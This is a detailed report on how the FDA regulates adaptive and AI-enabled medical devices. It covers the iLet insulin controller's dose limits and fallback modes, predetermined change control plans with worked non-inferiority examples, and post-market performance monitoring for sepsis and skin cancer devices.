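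The large difference in episodes of high glucose is partly an artefact of reporting. The protocol required staff to report failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body, only for the iLet group. Nearly all of that group's episodes came from such failures, and overall its members spent less time with high glucose. Still, the automatic safeguards do not adequately cover these failures. When a tube comes loose, the controller commands insulin that never reaches the patient. Glucose rises, the controller commands more, and a dose cap does not help. The trial relied on people to deal with this, giving iLet users ketone meters and instructions for recognising a failed set.

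Russell and colleagues report no ketoacidosis, but the FDA file lists two cases among iLet users, both related to infusion-set failures. These cases probably occurred in a third arm of the trial, which Russell and colleagues left for separate publication. Adults in that arm used the iLet with a faster-acting insulin, and the file's total of 440 participants implies that there were about 114 of them.

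Two children in the trial had long periods of high glucose even though the iLet was giving the most insulin its algorithms allowed. Doctors prescribed them an additional long-acting insulin. A limit that protects most patients from an overdose can leave a few undertreated, and further learning cannot help them because the estimate has already reached that limit.

Trial participants also used the fallback mode a good deal. The iLet dosed automatically for a median of 96% of the trial but had sensor data for only 89%, which suggests that a typical user spent well over an hour a day without sensor input. In an optional follow-on study lasting 48 to 60 hours, iLet users used fingersticks instead of the sensor. According to the file, this study and the main trial show that patients can safely use the mode temporarily. But the follow-on study began after 13 weeks of adaptation, when the learned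 basal profile was probably at its best, so it is weaker evidence for the mode's safety when a sensor fails on the second day of use.

None of this measures how much the limits themselves contribute. Every iLet had the same caps, so the trial tested the whole system and did not produce an equivalent of the catch rate that a manufacturer would need to claim a specific reduction in risk. In the file's brief account of safeguards, Beta Bionics says it traced all identified risks to adequate design controls, showed that it had implemented and validated the relevant features, and met every special control. The file compares the iLet's maximum doses with those of Control-IQ and describes the single-dose limits as "similar", but reports no test in which a cap stopped a bad dose. The comparison has no row for learning, although learning is the reason the iLet needs so few settings entered.

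### Fallback modes in FDA guidance and IEC 60601-1-10

Insulin systems are one type of physiologic closed-loop device, which measures something in the patient's body and adjusts treatment to control it. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives other examples, including ventilators that adjust oxygen, anaesthesia machines, and pumps that control blood pressure. Following IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for these controllers, it defines a fallback mode as the mode or state that a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

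The guidance treats fallback as a sequence that the manufacturer must design and test as a whole. The device must first detect the unsafe condition. If a sensor disconnects, for example, the device might alert the user and continue to deliver a drug at a predetermined level. It should show why it changed modes and how much drug it has already given, so that the user can take over safely. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, because the controller would otherwise miscount the total. The manufacturer should verify that the mode works and that users can complete their steps in time.

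The guidance suggests upper and lower limits on delivery, a limit on how fast delivery can change, and a limit on the total delivered over time, including any drug to which the body has not yet responded. The limit on the total guards against a slow overdose that an hourly cap can miss. The guidance also recommends warning the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. This warning would suit the two children in the iLet trial as well as a patient with a loose tube.

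The FDA warns that a controller can keep a patient's readings normal by steadily increasing treatment, so the usual alarms stay silent while the patient gets worse. It therefore recommends displaying current and past treatment delivery, with alarms where necessary. A controller that learns could hide the decline for longer, because it would adjust its estimate of what is normal for that patient as the need for treatment rises.

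The guidance contains little on machine learning. It calls for a description of the model, its training and how well the training data represent the intended patients, but refers manufacturers to the agency for advice on design and testing. IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), has a wider scope that includes adaptive controllers and neural networks. According to its introduction, classical software validation may be insufficient to keep risks acceptable under all clinical conditions. It also has a subclause on fallback modes. The Johner Institute adds that manufacturers must limit the range of the controlled variables if necessary, for instance by capping the heat a device can supply.

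The standard also distinguishes a controller from a simple safety interlock. The final draft of a 2020 amendment, the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), gives the example of a device that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls below a threshold. This device is not a physiologic closed-loop controller, because it doesn't restart or adjust the infusion. If it also restarts the infusion when oxygen recovers, it becomes one, and the manufacturer has to meet the standard's requirements for development and testing. An insulin monitor that suspends and resumes delivery is also a controller. Automatic recovery makes a monitor more useful but adds a second control loop that can fail.

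### Did the FDA say that no such device exists?

In November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, a digital health official at the FDA, told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported the remark and described AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms cannot change over time. Yet the FDA had cleared the iLet 18 months earlier and said in its announcement that the device's algorithm "learns over time".

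The two statements are compatible if Paulsen was referring only to devices that the FDA counts as AI-enabled, and by "adaptive" meant a machine learning model that updates itself after sale. Healthcare Dive reports no definition from Paulsen, so this reading is an inference. The iLet's file describes adaptive control algorithms but does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. Engineers have long built controllers that have a fixed structure and adjust a few parameters to suit the process they control. The 2020 amendment to IEC 60601-1-10 treats such tuning as ordinary and gives the example of a device for newborns that uses pulse rate to adjust how strongly it responds to blood oxygen.

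The distinction is less firm than it sounds, because a neural network that learns during use also keeps a fixed structure and changes its numbers, only many more of them. The FDA's 2019 definition of a locked algorithm doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the latest glucose reading, the iLet is not locked, since its response to that reading changes with use. If the input is everything the device has recorded since the first day, the iLet always gives the same result for the same history, but so would many neural networks that learn from their users. In practice, the iLet differs from these networks because little of it can change and fixed caps apply to the result.

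If Paulsen's statement was meant to cover every device that learns from its user, it was already wrong when Paulsen made it. In the narrower sense it may have been right, but it is now two years old, and recent clearances of insulin devices don't show whether it still holds. For example, the FDA (2026) cleared a version of the iLet pump with a predetermined change control plan in April 2026. The clearance covers the pump, not the dosing software, and such a plan can authorise planned updates without any learning during use.

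### How far the case generalises

Insulin dosing has three features that make automatic safeguards effective. The sensor measures glucose, which is also what the device controls, so the effects of a bad dose usually show up within hours, often in time to correct it. The output is an amount of drug, which a designer can cap. And a preset dose keeps most patients safe long enough to replace a sensor or switch to injections.

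Other closed-loop devices share these features to varying degrees. A ventilator that adjusts oxygen gets rapid feedback and can return to a fixed setting while alerting a nurse. An anaesthesia controller has a harder task because it infers the depth of unconsciousness from brain signals that other drugs and surgical equipment can disturb. It also can't just stop during an operation, so its fallback depends on an anaesthetist who has followed the case closely enough to take over.

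The intensive care alarm described earlier is further from relying on automatic limits and fallback modes, because it predicts an event that may be hours away. If staff treat the patient after an alarm and nothing happens, nobody can easily tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. Taking readings every few minutes doesn't solve this, because no reading directly measures whether the prediction was right.

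Diagnostic models usually get no quick feedback. When a model finds no cancer on a scan, no evidence arrives in the next five minutes to show whether it was right. The output is often a category, which cannot be capped like a dose. A radiologist reading the scan without the model may well serve as a fallback, but when the model misreads an ordinary-looking scan, nothing prompts the device to switch to that fallback.

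If the iLet learns badly, the error affects one patient, whose own glucose readings can expose it. A diagnostic model that learned during use would more likely be shared, so an error could affect more patients, and there would be no such readings to reveal it.

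## How does an FDA change control plan use monitoring?

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update a device without a new submission for each change. Signs of drift found through monitoring may trigger retraining, and monitoring after the update can show whether the new version is working or should be rolled back. But the manufacturer can release the update only if it passes tests that the FDA accepted in advance.

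### From discussion paper to law

In the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, a change control plan had two parts. One listed the changes the manufacturer expected to make, and the other, the "algorithm change protocol", described how the device would stay safe and effective. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), a statistical study published later that year, found specific designs and requirements for the protocol "noticeably absent" from the FDA's paper.

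Congress gave change control plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that would normally need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval needs neither if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved. The section covers devices with or without AI. It also lets the FDA require a plan to include performance requirements for changes, labelling that reflects them, and notification if the device does not function as intended. The notification provision comes closest to requiring monitoring, because a manufacturer must detect a failure before it can report it.

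The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences between the two and considered the new title the most noteworthy because it covers AI in general, not only machine learning. Healthcare Dive also noted a new section on version control.

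The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued in August 2025. The reissue seems to have changed little of substance. The agency's page for it lists no changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the December 2024 text, and StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the same three parts. These summaries can miss smaller changes in wording. EU law has a comparable idea called pre-determined changes.

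### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, adding new sources of the same type of input, and using the device in a subgroup of the original patient population. For example, a plan for software that analyses skin lesions might allow new smartphones whose cameras meet minimum specifications stated in the plan. To use a thermographic camera that the plan doesn't mention, the manufacturer would need a new submission. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

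The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

| Component | What it covers | Example for the intensive care alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collecting data, setting the reference standard, keeping test data away from developers | Which hospitals supply patients, and who decides whether a patient became unstable |
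| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Retrain after a set number of new events |
| Performance evaluation | Study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Fewer false alarms with almost no loss of sensitivity |
| Update procedures | Release, labelling, communication with users, monitoring afterwards | Release notes, and checks for missed events |

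The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It also explains how the protocol's tests address the risks. The manufacturer writes it before any retraining, so it is partly a forecast.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval submission. If it grants a De Novo request that includes a plan, it expects to write special controls for the new device type, which may include requirements for such plans. If problems with a plan remain unresolved, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the FDA may authorise the device without it.

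Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results in its own records. If it later files a submission for another change, it should summarise the updates it has made, but the agency does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The FDA therefore makes its judgement before the tests are run, when it can examine only the test method.

### The intensive care alarm in numbers

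The FDA illustrates this with the intensive care alarm from its 2019 paper. To release a version with fewer false alarms, the manufacturer must keep any loss of sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it agreed in advance to tolerate. The guidance uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers here are illustrative.

If the authorised alarm catches 90% of real events and the margin is 3 percentage points, the manufacturer must show, with 95% confidence limits, that the new version catches more than 87%, and that false alarms have fallen significantly. It tests both versions on 1,000 events from 20,000 patient-days of recordings that the developers have never seen.

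| | Authorised version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 900 (90%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | Baseline fixed at 90% | About 87.4% to 91.3% |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 18% | 23% |

The retrained version passes because the whole interval lies above 87% and the drop in false alarms is far too large to be chance, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. In the test, the new version missed five more events but raised 1,000 fewer false alarms. The true increase in missed events could be as high as 26 per 1,000, which is within the margin.

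The same model would fail with a smaller test set. If it caught 179 of only 200 events, its sensitivity would still be 89.5%, but the interval's lower bound would be about 84.5%.

In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins, with no change in false alarm rate or sensitivity. To add prediction to the device's indications for use, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan covered detection at onset and included no method for testing predictions.

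Small losses could still add up. If each version only had to come within 3 points of the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 75% without any version failing a test. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". To guard against it, the guidance recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Similarly, Section 515C requires makers of later 510(k) devices to compare them with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

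It is harder to rule out a model passing by chance. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% would still pass this test about once in 40 attempts. If a manufacturer tested ten such models, each on fresh data, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* compares approval rules that control such errors over a series of updates with simpler rules that offer no such guarantee. The FDA asks for a statistical plan and for safeguards when developers reuse test data, but it sets no limit on the error rate over the life of a change control plan.

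### Automatic and local updates

A plan can cover both updates the manufacturer releases by hand and updates the software makes on its own, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The manufacturer should state which kind it intends, how often updates will happen, and whether every device will receive the same one. The agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but that they add complexity. It suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails" on what the software may change and advises manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before submitting them.

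A guardrail for the alarm might let the software adjust the threshold only within a range the manufacturer has already tested. This resembles the fixed caps on the iLet's insulin doses, but the guardrail restricts the model's learning rather than each output. The guidance doesn't work through such a case, and it describes none of its six example devices as updating itself.

Automatic updates also need an automatic rule for deciding whether the new model is good enough. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies such rules for settings where patients or practice change over time. It criticises existing methods because their error bounds are too wide to be useful over realistic periods, and because they control error only relative to the best available series of updates, which could itself perform badly. A manufacturer would therefore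 struggle to prove in advance that an automatic rule will keep the alarm's sensitivity above 87%.

Local updates have a simpler problem, a shortage of data. In one of the guidance's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to work better for patients with a particular condition, and releases the new version only at the relevant sites. The alarm's manufacturer might want to do the same for a single hospital. But if that hospital has 60 events a year, even a model that caught 57 of them would fail the test above, because the lower bound of the confidence interval would be about 86%. The manufacturer could pool data from similar hospitals, wait several years, or ask the FDA to accept a wider margin. Monitoring after release would face the same shortage.

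### Where monitoring enters

The FDA gives three examples of what might trigger retraining: reaching a certain amount of new data, observing drift, or reaching a scheduled date. A drift trigger makes performance monitoring part of the plan, because the manufacturer must track the model or its inputs to detect drift. The trigger only starts the retraining, and the new model still has to pass every test.

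Drift can also make the test ambiguous. Suppose a new make of oxygen sensor lowers the authorised alarm's sensitivity from 90% to 84% among current patients, and a retrained model reaches 86%. The guidance's example refers both to the original device and to its baseline sensitivity. If the manufacturer compares the retrained model with the fixed baseline of 90%, the model falls below the floor of 87% and stays off the market, although it is better than the version in use. If the manufacturer instead runs the original model on the same current patients, the retrained model passes easily, but a model with a sensitivity of 83% might also pass, given enough test data. A careful plan would state which comparison applies and add an absolute minimum sensitivity.

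Most of the guidance's detail on monitoring is in an appendix of questions for manufacturers to consider. Nine of them concern monitoring after release:

| Question | What the FDA asks | Illustrative answer for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4.d.1 | How will the manufacturer track adverse events for different updates? | Record the software version with every report |
| 4.d.2 | Is there a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why is it unnecessary? Will users receive it? | Compare alarms with confirmed events at ten hospitals, and send them the plan |
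| 4.d.3 | Will users receive information about the monitoring and, if not, why not? | Publish results in the release notes |
| 4.d.4 | How, and how often, will the manufacturer look for changes in safety and effectiveness? | Check false alarms monthly and missed events quarterly |
| 4.d.5 | How will it identify changes in patient subgroups? | Report sensitivity by age, sex and ethnicity |
| 4.d.6 | How will it respond to new risks or newly recognised high-risk subgroups? | Warn hospitals and restrict use in the affected group |
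| 4.d.7 | How will it respond to unexpected performance problems, or to more adverse events than with earlier versions? | Investigate, and pause further updates |
| 4.d.8 | How will it track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events? | Review cases where a patient collapsed without an alarm but recovered |
| 4.d.9 | Are there criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version? | Roll back if confirmed sensitivity falls below 87% |

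These questions are broad, and the FDA notes that some may not apply to every device. None of them specifies how large a decline the monitoring must detect, or how quickly. Question 4.d.2 lets a manufacturer explain why it needs no monitoring plan beyond the general rules for all devices.

Question 4.d.8 addresses a gap in ordinary safety reporting. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, points out that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. For example, an alarm that misses slightly more events each month may never produce a case that anyone recognises as a malfunction.

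Rollback works best when the update itself caused the problem. If the hospital's patients or equipment have changed, the earlier version may do worse than the current one, because its training data are older. The alarm's manufacturer would need to run both versions on recent data before choosing between them. Putting the criteria for that choice in the plan helps, because the FDA then reviews them before anyone has to make an urgent decision.

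All nine questions concern performance monitoring. The FDA addresses runtime monitors only indirectly. For example, it asks how the manufacturer will verify critical safety features, such as alarms, after updating reusable equipment, and how the manufacturer will check that retraining one part of the software leaves other functions unaffected. These questions give a reviewer grounds to ask whether an input check or dose limiter still works with the new model. In the guidance, the FDA does not ask the manufacturer to measure the monitor's catch rate again.

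### What earns permission for a change

The FDA's guidance is stricter about testing than about monitoring. It recommends that a protocol state that if a change fails its evaluation and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it will record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it traces the cause to something unrelated to the plan. The guidance has no similar rule that makes a release depend on monitoring results from the previous version. In its six examples, the FDA allows changes because the plan specified them and the manufacturer followed the protocol, and never cites monitoring after release as a reason.

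An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed the same pattern. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer updated the locked model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. Before deploying the new version, the manufacturer had to show that it met the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears), and that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups. For these tests, no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

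The FDA thus relies mainly on a test method that it has reviewed, with monitoring as a backup that limits how long a mistake can last. This approach suits planned retraining better than continuous learning, which leaves no pause for testing and so relies more on guardrails and monitoring. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers monitoring more broadly.

### When a manufacturer departs from the plan

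The FDA counts it as a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its authorised plan. In the ventilator example, a manufacturer retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Although the change was on the authorised list, the manufacturer needs a new submission because it did not test the change in the agreed way. A manufacturer can still choose not to make a planned change, or to submit it for ordinary review.

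According to the guidance, releasing a device despite a deviation from the plan would generally make it "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that fail to meet the Act's requirements. Federal law prohibits selling such devices across state lines, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The guidance is nonbinding, but the monitoring plan belongs to the update procedures, which are part of the protocol, so monitoring probably has more force than the guidance's questions alone suggest. A manufacturer that promised quarterly checks of each subgroup and then skipped them would not be following its authorised plan. The guidance doesn't discuss this case, and its examples of deviations concern data, retraining and failed performance criteria. Still, a manufacturer would be unwise to assume it could drop the checks without consequence.

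### Changing the monitor itself

A monitor may need to change along with the model. Suppose the alarm has a risk control that detects unfamiliar patients and uses fixed thresholds for them instead of the model's result. If the manufacturer retrains the model on data from a new group of hospitals without updating the detector, it will continue to flag patients from those hospitals, and they will get little benefit from the better model. If the manufacturer loosens the detector, more patients will receive the model's result, including some whom the model may handle badly.

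If the plan covers only the model, it does not cover loosening the detector. That change alters a risk control, so it may need a new submission under the ordinary rules. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should also consult the plan's impact assessment to see whether the change "introduces or significantly modifies risk mitigations".

A better approach may be to include changes to the detector in the plan from the start, with their own test. For example, the manufacturer could require the adjusted detector to flag at least 95% of a fixed set of cases that the model is known to handle badly. The guidance does not appear to rule this out, though none of its examples includes a change to a monitor.

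Changing a performance monitoring programme can also require review because the programme is part of the plan. The FDA generally expects changes to an authorised plan to need a new submission. In some cases a manufacturer can use a Special 510(k), a route for changes to its own device that can be evaluated with established methods. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum also expects most revisions to need reauthorisation, although some jurisdictions may allow minor ones without it.

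This prevents a manufacturer from quietly weakening its monitoring, for instance by investigating only 10-point falls in sensitivity after promising to investigate 3-point falls. It could also slow improvements. A manufacturer can reduce that problem by writing its commitments as minimums, such as checks "at least quarterly", so more frequent checks still comply with the plan.

### How many devices have plans

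A minority of newly authorised AI devices have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices it examined from 2024, and 15 of those 28 were radiology devices. The share has not obviously grown since. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 authorisations from April to June 2026, and 12 of them (14%) referred to plans.

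These figures allow only a rough estimate of the total number of change control plans. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 977 authorisations of AI devices from January 2023 to June 2026. If 15% of them included plans, the total would be about 150. The true number may be lower, since the FDA published its first draft guidance on these plans only in April 2023.

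Researchers have not settled why so few manufacturers use plans. In a research letter covered by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues call the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization* quotes research on devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 that attributes low adoption to "unidentified barriers". One possible reason is that manufacturers often can't specify their next change precisely enough. Innolitics found 12 Special 510(k)s in the same quarter of 2026, covering changes to model outputs, patient populations and clinical integrations, among other things. Many such changes would be hard to describe and test in advance.

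The counts show whether a plan exists but not what monitoring it contains, and public summaries may also omit this information. The FDA recommends that the summaries cover the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Monitoring is not on that list, so a manufacturer can follow the recommendation without disclosing whether it monitors the device.

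Outsiders would also struggle to check whether performance has declined in a particular subgroup, because they often lack a baseline. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, only 77 gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 gave race or ethnicity.

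## Does the FDA accept performance monitoring as a risk control?

The FDA accepts performance monitoring as a risk control but usually lets manufacturers decide whether to rely on it. For a few types of AI device, the agency requires some form of monitoring after sale, but it pairs this with clinical testing rather than treating monitoring as sufficient.

### What the 2025 draft guidance proposes

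The FDA sets out its position most fully in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI devices should submit for review and how they should manage the devices after sale. It was still a draft in October 2026.

The section on monitoring starts with two reasons why users may not notice drift. A device may run inside a highly automated process that people rarely check. Or it may predict something that a different clinician observes later, so nobody connects the prediction with the outcome. For example, if the intensive care alarm described earlier fails to sound, the nurse who relied on it may have gone home by the time the patient collapses.

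The FDA concedes that "it may not be possible to completely control risks" through development and testing before sale, because the setting in which a device is used can change after authorisation. It adds that drift does not always raise concerns about harm, and asks manufacturers to judge drift's effect on safety as part of their risk management.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers that "elect to employ proactive performance monitoring as a means of risk control" describe their monitoring plan in the premarket submission, within the risk management file where appropriate. The word "elect" indicates that this reliance is voluntary. By calling monitoring a means of "risk control", the FDA puts it in the same category as a dose limiter, whereas ISO's draft guidance on machine learning covers accuracy tracking under post-production activities.

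The draft is vague about how much a monitoring plan helps a manufacturer. It says that including one "may help to reduce uncertainty and support FDA's evaluation of risk controls". The monitoring section doesn't say that a manufacturer with a good plan may run a smaller study or record a lower risk.

The draft's cybersecurity section is more concrete and also covers runtime monitors. It suggests strict checks that incoming data fit expected patterns, to counter attackers who craft inputs to deceive a model. It also suggests continuous performance monitoring, among other measures, to protect against forged data that could bias a model.

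### How monitoring can lower a risk

Performance monitoring reduces harm by shortening the time that a failing model stays in use. Suppose hospitals use the intensive care alarm on 2,000 patients a month, and a new make of sensor causes it to miss one extra collapse per 1,000 patients, or two a month. If monitoring leads to a fix after four months, the alarm will have missed eight extra collapses, compared with 48 if nobody notices for two years.

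Monitoring has then prevented 40 of the 48 misses, so the manufacturer can claim less harm over the device's life, but not a lower risk for the patient currently connected to the alarm. The claim also depends heavily on how quickly the manufacturer fixes the problem. If the fix took 20 months, monitoring would prevent only eight misses.

To verify a monitoring programme as ISO 14971 requires, a manufacturer could replay old hospital data with an artificial decline added and measure how long the programme takes to raise a flag. The FDA's draft lists these possible parts of a monitoring plan, none of which is such a test:

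- methods for detecting changes in the model's performance and assessing what they mean for safety and effectiveness;
- methods for tracking likely causes, such as changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data or users' behaviour, and corrupted data such as missing values or duplicate records;
- software processes that include ways to monitor the device where it is in use;
- a plan for releasing updates and other corrections in good time;
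- procedures for telling users about the results and any corrections.

The draft sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or frequency of checks. Some leeway is reasonable, because a scan reader and a dosing algorithm need different measures. But without evidence of how quickly a monitoring plan would detect a decline in performance, a reviewer has little basis for deciding how much risk the plan removes. The draft also suggests a predetermined change control plan as one way to make corrections.

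### The answer by route to market

Whether a manufacturer has to show the FDA a monitoring plan depends mainly on its route to market.

| Route | When the FDA expects a monitoring plan | Share of listed AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Generally not, unless a special control for the device type requires one or "certain circumstances" apply | 96.2% |
| De Novo | When a plan is necessary to control the risks of the new device type, in which case the FDA may make it a special control | 2.5% |
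| PMA | When the FDA makes a plan a condition of approval | 1.3% |

IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices as of 5 September 2026, of which 1,553 had a 510(k) number. Most AI devices therefore reach the market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't normally require a monitoring plan. Some of the 1,553 may belong to device types that do require monitoring, so the share of devices with no monitoring requirement is uncertain.

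The draft doesn't define the "certain circumstances" in which a 510(k) would need a plan. The nearest hint is a passage on quality systems, the procedures by which manufacturers design, make and correct their devices. The FDA generally doesn't assess these when it reviews a 510(k), but says it may sometimes look at details to ensure "adequate ongoing performance", and that this can help support a finding of substantial equivalence. A reviewer worried about drift could presumably ask for a plan on this basis, and a good one could help the device win clearance, though a manufacturer can't count on that in advance.

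Manufacturers may also include a plan voluntarily in any submission. The draft's monitoring section doesn't specify what happens if a manufacturer later abandons a voluntary plan, whereas departing from an authorised change control plan can make the device illegal to sell.

A condition of approval, unlike a special control, applies only to the device that the FDA approved. Neither tool is specific to AI. The FDA lists post-market surveillance and patient registries among its examples of special controls.

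### A sepsis score that its maker must monitor

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis, uses up to 22 inputs from a patient's health record to calculate a risk score and place the patient in one of four risk categories. Doctors use it with other findings to judge whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours.

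The FDA granted the device's De Novo request in April 2024 and attached seven special controls. The last requires the manufacturer to "develop and implement a post-market performance management plan". Under the plan, the manufacturer must regularly assess how the device performs in real use on its intended patients. The plan must include methods for detecting changes in performance, identifying why results differ from those in the validation study, and assessing the implications for safety and effectiveness. It must also include procedures for telling users how the device currently performs.

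The order also matches each risk with "mitigation measures", which shows what the FDA expects monitoring to achieve. "Post-market management" appears against three of the four risks:

| Risk | Other measures the FDA lists | Monitoring listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm failure puts a patient in the wrong risk category | Clinical and non-clinical testing, software checks, labelling | Yes |
| Bias, or poor performance outside the study population | Clinical testing, labelling | Yes |
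| Poor, missing or unsupported inputs | Clinical and non-clinical testing, software checks, labelling | Yes |
| Staff rely too much on the score or misread it | Human factors assessment, labelling, information shown with the score | No |

The FDA formally credits monitoring as a risk control here, because it names monitoring as a measure against specific risks. As with insulin controllers, a device must meet the special controls to be in class II, so a maker of similar sepsis software must have a monitoring plan to use the 510(k) route. But the order doesn't separate the effect of monitoring from that of testing, so it doesn't show how much either one reduces the risk.

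The omission in the last row is a little surprising, because staff may rely on a score more after using it for a year, and a study before sale cannot measure that. A monitoring programme could at least track how often doctors act on a high score or overrule a low one.

The row on inputs shows where a runtime monitor would do better than a quarterly review. If a hospital laboratory started reporting a blood marker in different units, a range check could reject the first wrong value and withhold the score. A quarterly review would find the problem only after the device had scored many patients. The special controls require tests of how missing and altered inputs affect the score, but they don't specifically require a check that runs during use.

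The monitoring requirement is also loose. It sets no minimum sensitivity, sample size or interval between assessments, and it doesn't require the manufacturer to send the results to the FDA. It also doesn't cover correcting a decline in performance, which the manufacturer must handle under its general duties.

### Skin cancer devices and evidence collected after sale

In March 2026 the FDA let data collected after a device is sold supply part of the evidence that it works. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved certain skin cancer devices from class III to class II, so manufacturers can use a 510(k) instead of premarket approval. The order drew on two approved devices. MelaFind images a skin lesion at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense measures the lesion's electrical properties. Dermatologists use them for extra information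 when considering a biopsy.

Under the new special controls, a manufacturer must show that doctors who use the device classify lesions more accurately than doctors without it. The device alone must also detect at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer gives a clinical reason for a lower figure. The evidence can come from testing before sale or from "a combination of premarket clinical performance validation testing and post-market surveillance". The FDA requires surveillance by default but can waive it if the premarket data are strong enough.

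The FDA lists surveillance as a measure against false negatives and false positives. One purpose is to learn about patients in whom skin cancer is rare. Suppose a premarket study includes only ten melanomas in people with dark skin, and the device detects nine. Its measured sensitivity in this group is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. If surveillance brings the total to 90 detected out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%. A premarket study large enough to find 100 melanomas in this group might take years and delay the device for everyone else.

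The FDA made a similar trade-off for DermaSensor, another skin cancer device. In a statement quoted by The Hospitalist, the agency required further clinical testing after sale in groups representative of the US population, including those that contributed few melanomas to the premarket studies because the disease is relatively uncommon in them. Until the results arrive, doctors have less evidence on how far to trust the device for patients in these groups.

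The FDA's original proposal did not include the surveillance requirement for the reclassified devices. When an advisory panel discussed the plan in July 2022, most members thought the agency had too little information to set any special controls. Several wanted data from real-world use, and some worried that results from studies of past cases would not match performance in the clinic. The FDA disagreed that it needed such data before setting special controls, noting that the devices only supplement a dermatologist's judgement. But it added the surveillance requirement to "partially address" the concern.

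The timetable is slow. The FDA generally expects a study protocol within 30 days of clearance and aims to approve it within 90 days. The manufacturer should then enrol the first patient within six months, half the patients within two years and all of them within three. A final report follows three months after the last patient's follow-up. A device could therefore be on sale for about three and a half years before the final result, although the FDA expects progress reports every year. If the device missed too many melanomas in one group, many patients would already have relied on it.

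This surveillance is also a study that ends, so it may miss a decline that starts in year five. When the panel raised drift, the FDA replied that MelaFind and Nevisense have fixed algorithms that do not change with use. That reply addresses concerns about devices that learn, but not about drift, which also affects fixed algorithms. The FDA did acknowledge that doctors' accuracy with the device may change over time, and it cited surveillance as part of its response.

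The order makes adaptive devices harder to authorize, even if they are monitored. The FDA says an algorithm that isn't fixed would "very likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". If it did, the device could not count as substantially equivalent to the existing ones, and its maker would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval. Deliberate updates to a fixed algorithm are easier, because the FDA reviews them under its ordinary rules for software changes.

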